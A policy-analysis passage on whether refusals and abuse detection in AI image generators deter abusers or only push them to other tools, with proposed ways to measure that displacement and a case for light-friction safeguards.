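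The disagreement is about m, the share of blocked images that the same people go on to make elsewhere. Detection prevents the remaining share, 1 − m. Suppose 90% of would-be abusers give up after a refusal and the other 10% go elsewhere. Detection then prevents 90% of the images if everyone would have made the same number, but only half if the determined 10% would have made half of them. No published study seems to have measured m for image generators. Operators can't measure it alone either, because an account that stops being used after a block looks the same whether its owner gave up or went elsewhere.

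Hotlines that help victims could help show whether detection deters abusers or pushes them to other tools. Hotlines see abusive images whichever tool people used to make them, and some images carry origin marks such as SynthID. If marked images become rarer while the total stays the same, abuse is probably moving to other tools. If the total falls too, deterrence is more likely. The count would be rough because images can lose their marks.

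Driving abuse to other generators may still reduce harm while the best generators are on hosted services. OpenAI warns that, without safeguards, the greater realism of Images 2.5 could allow more convincing deepfakes. An attacker who turns to an older open model may get a less believable picture, though this benefit of driving abuse elsewhere shrinks each time a better open model appears.

On present evidence, friction probably deters most casual users but only inconveniences determined ones. This favours measures that burden honest users little, such as checking every finished picture, giving brief refusals and pausing an account for a day after a clear violation. Identity checks for everyone and long prompt histories are harder to justify, because they burden all users to stop people who can easily leave. Child abuse is an exception, because a report to the police can lead to a child who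 needs help. Detecting an attempt is therefore valuable even if it doesn't deter the person who made it.
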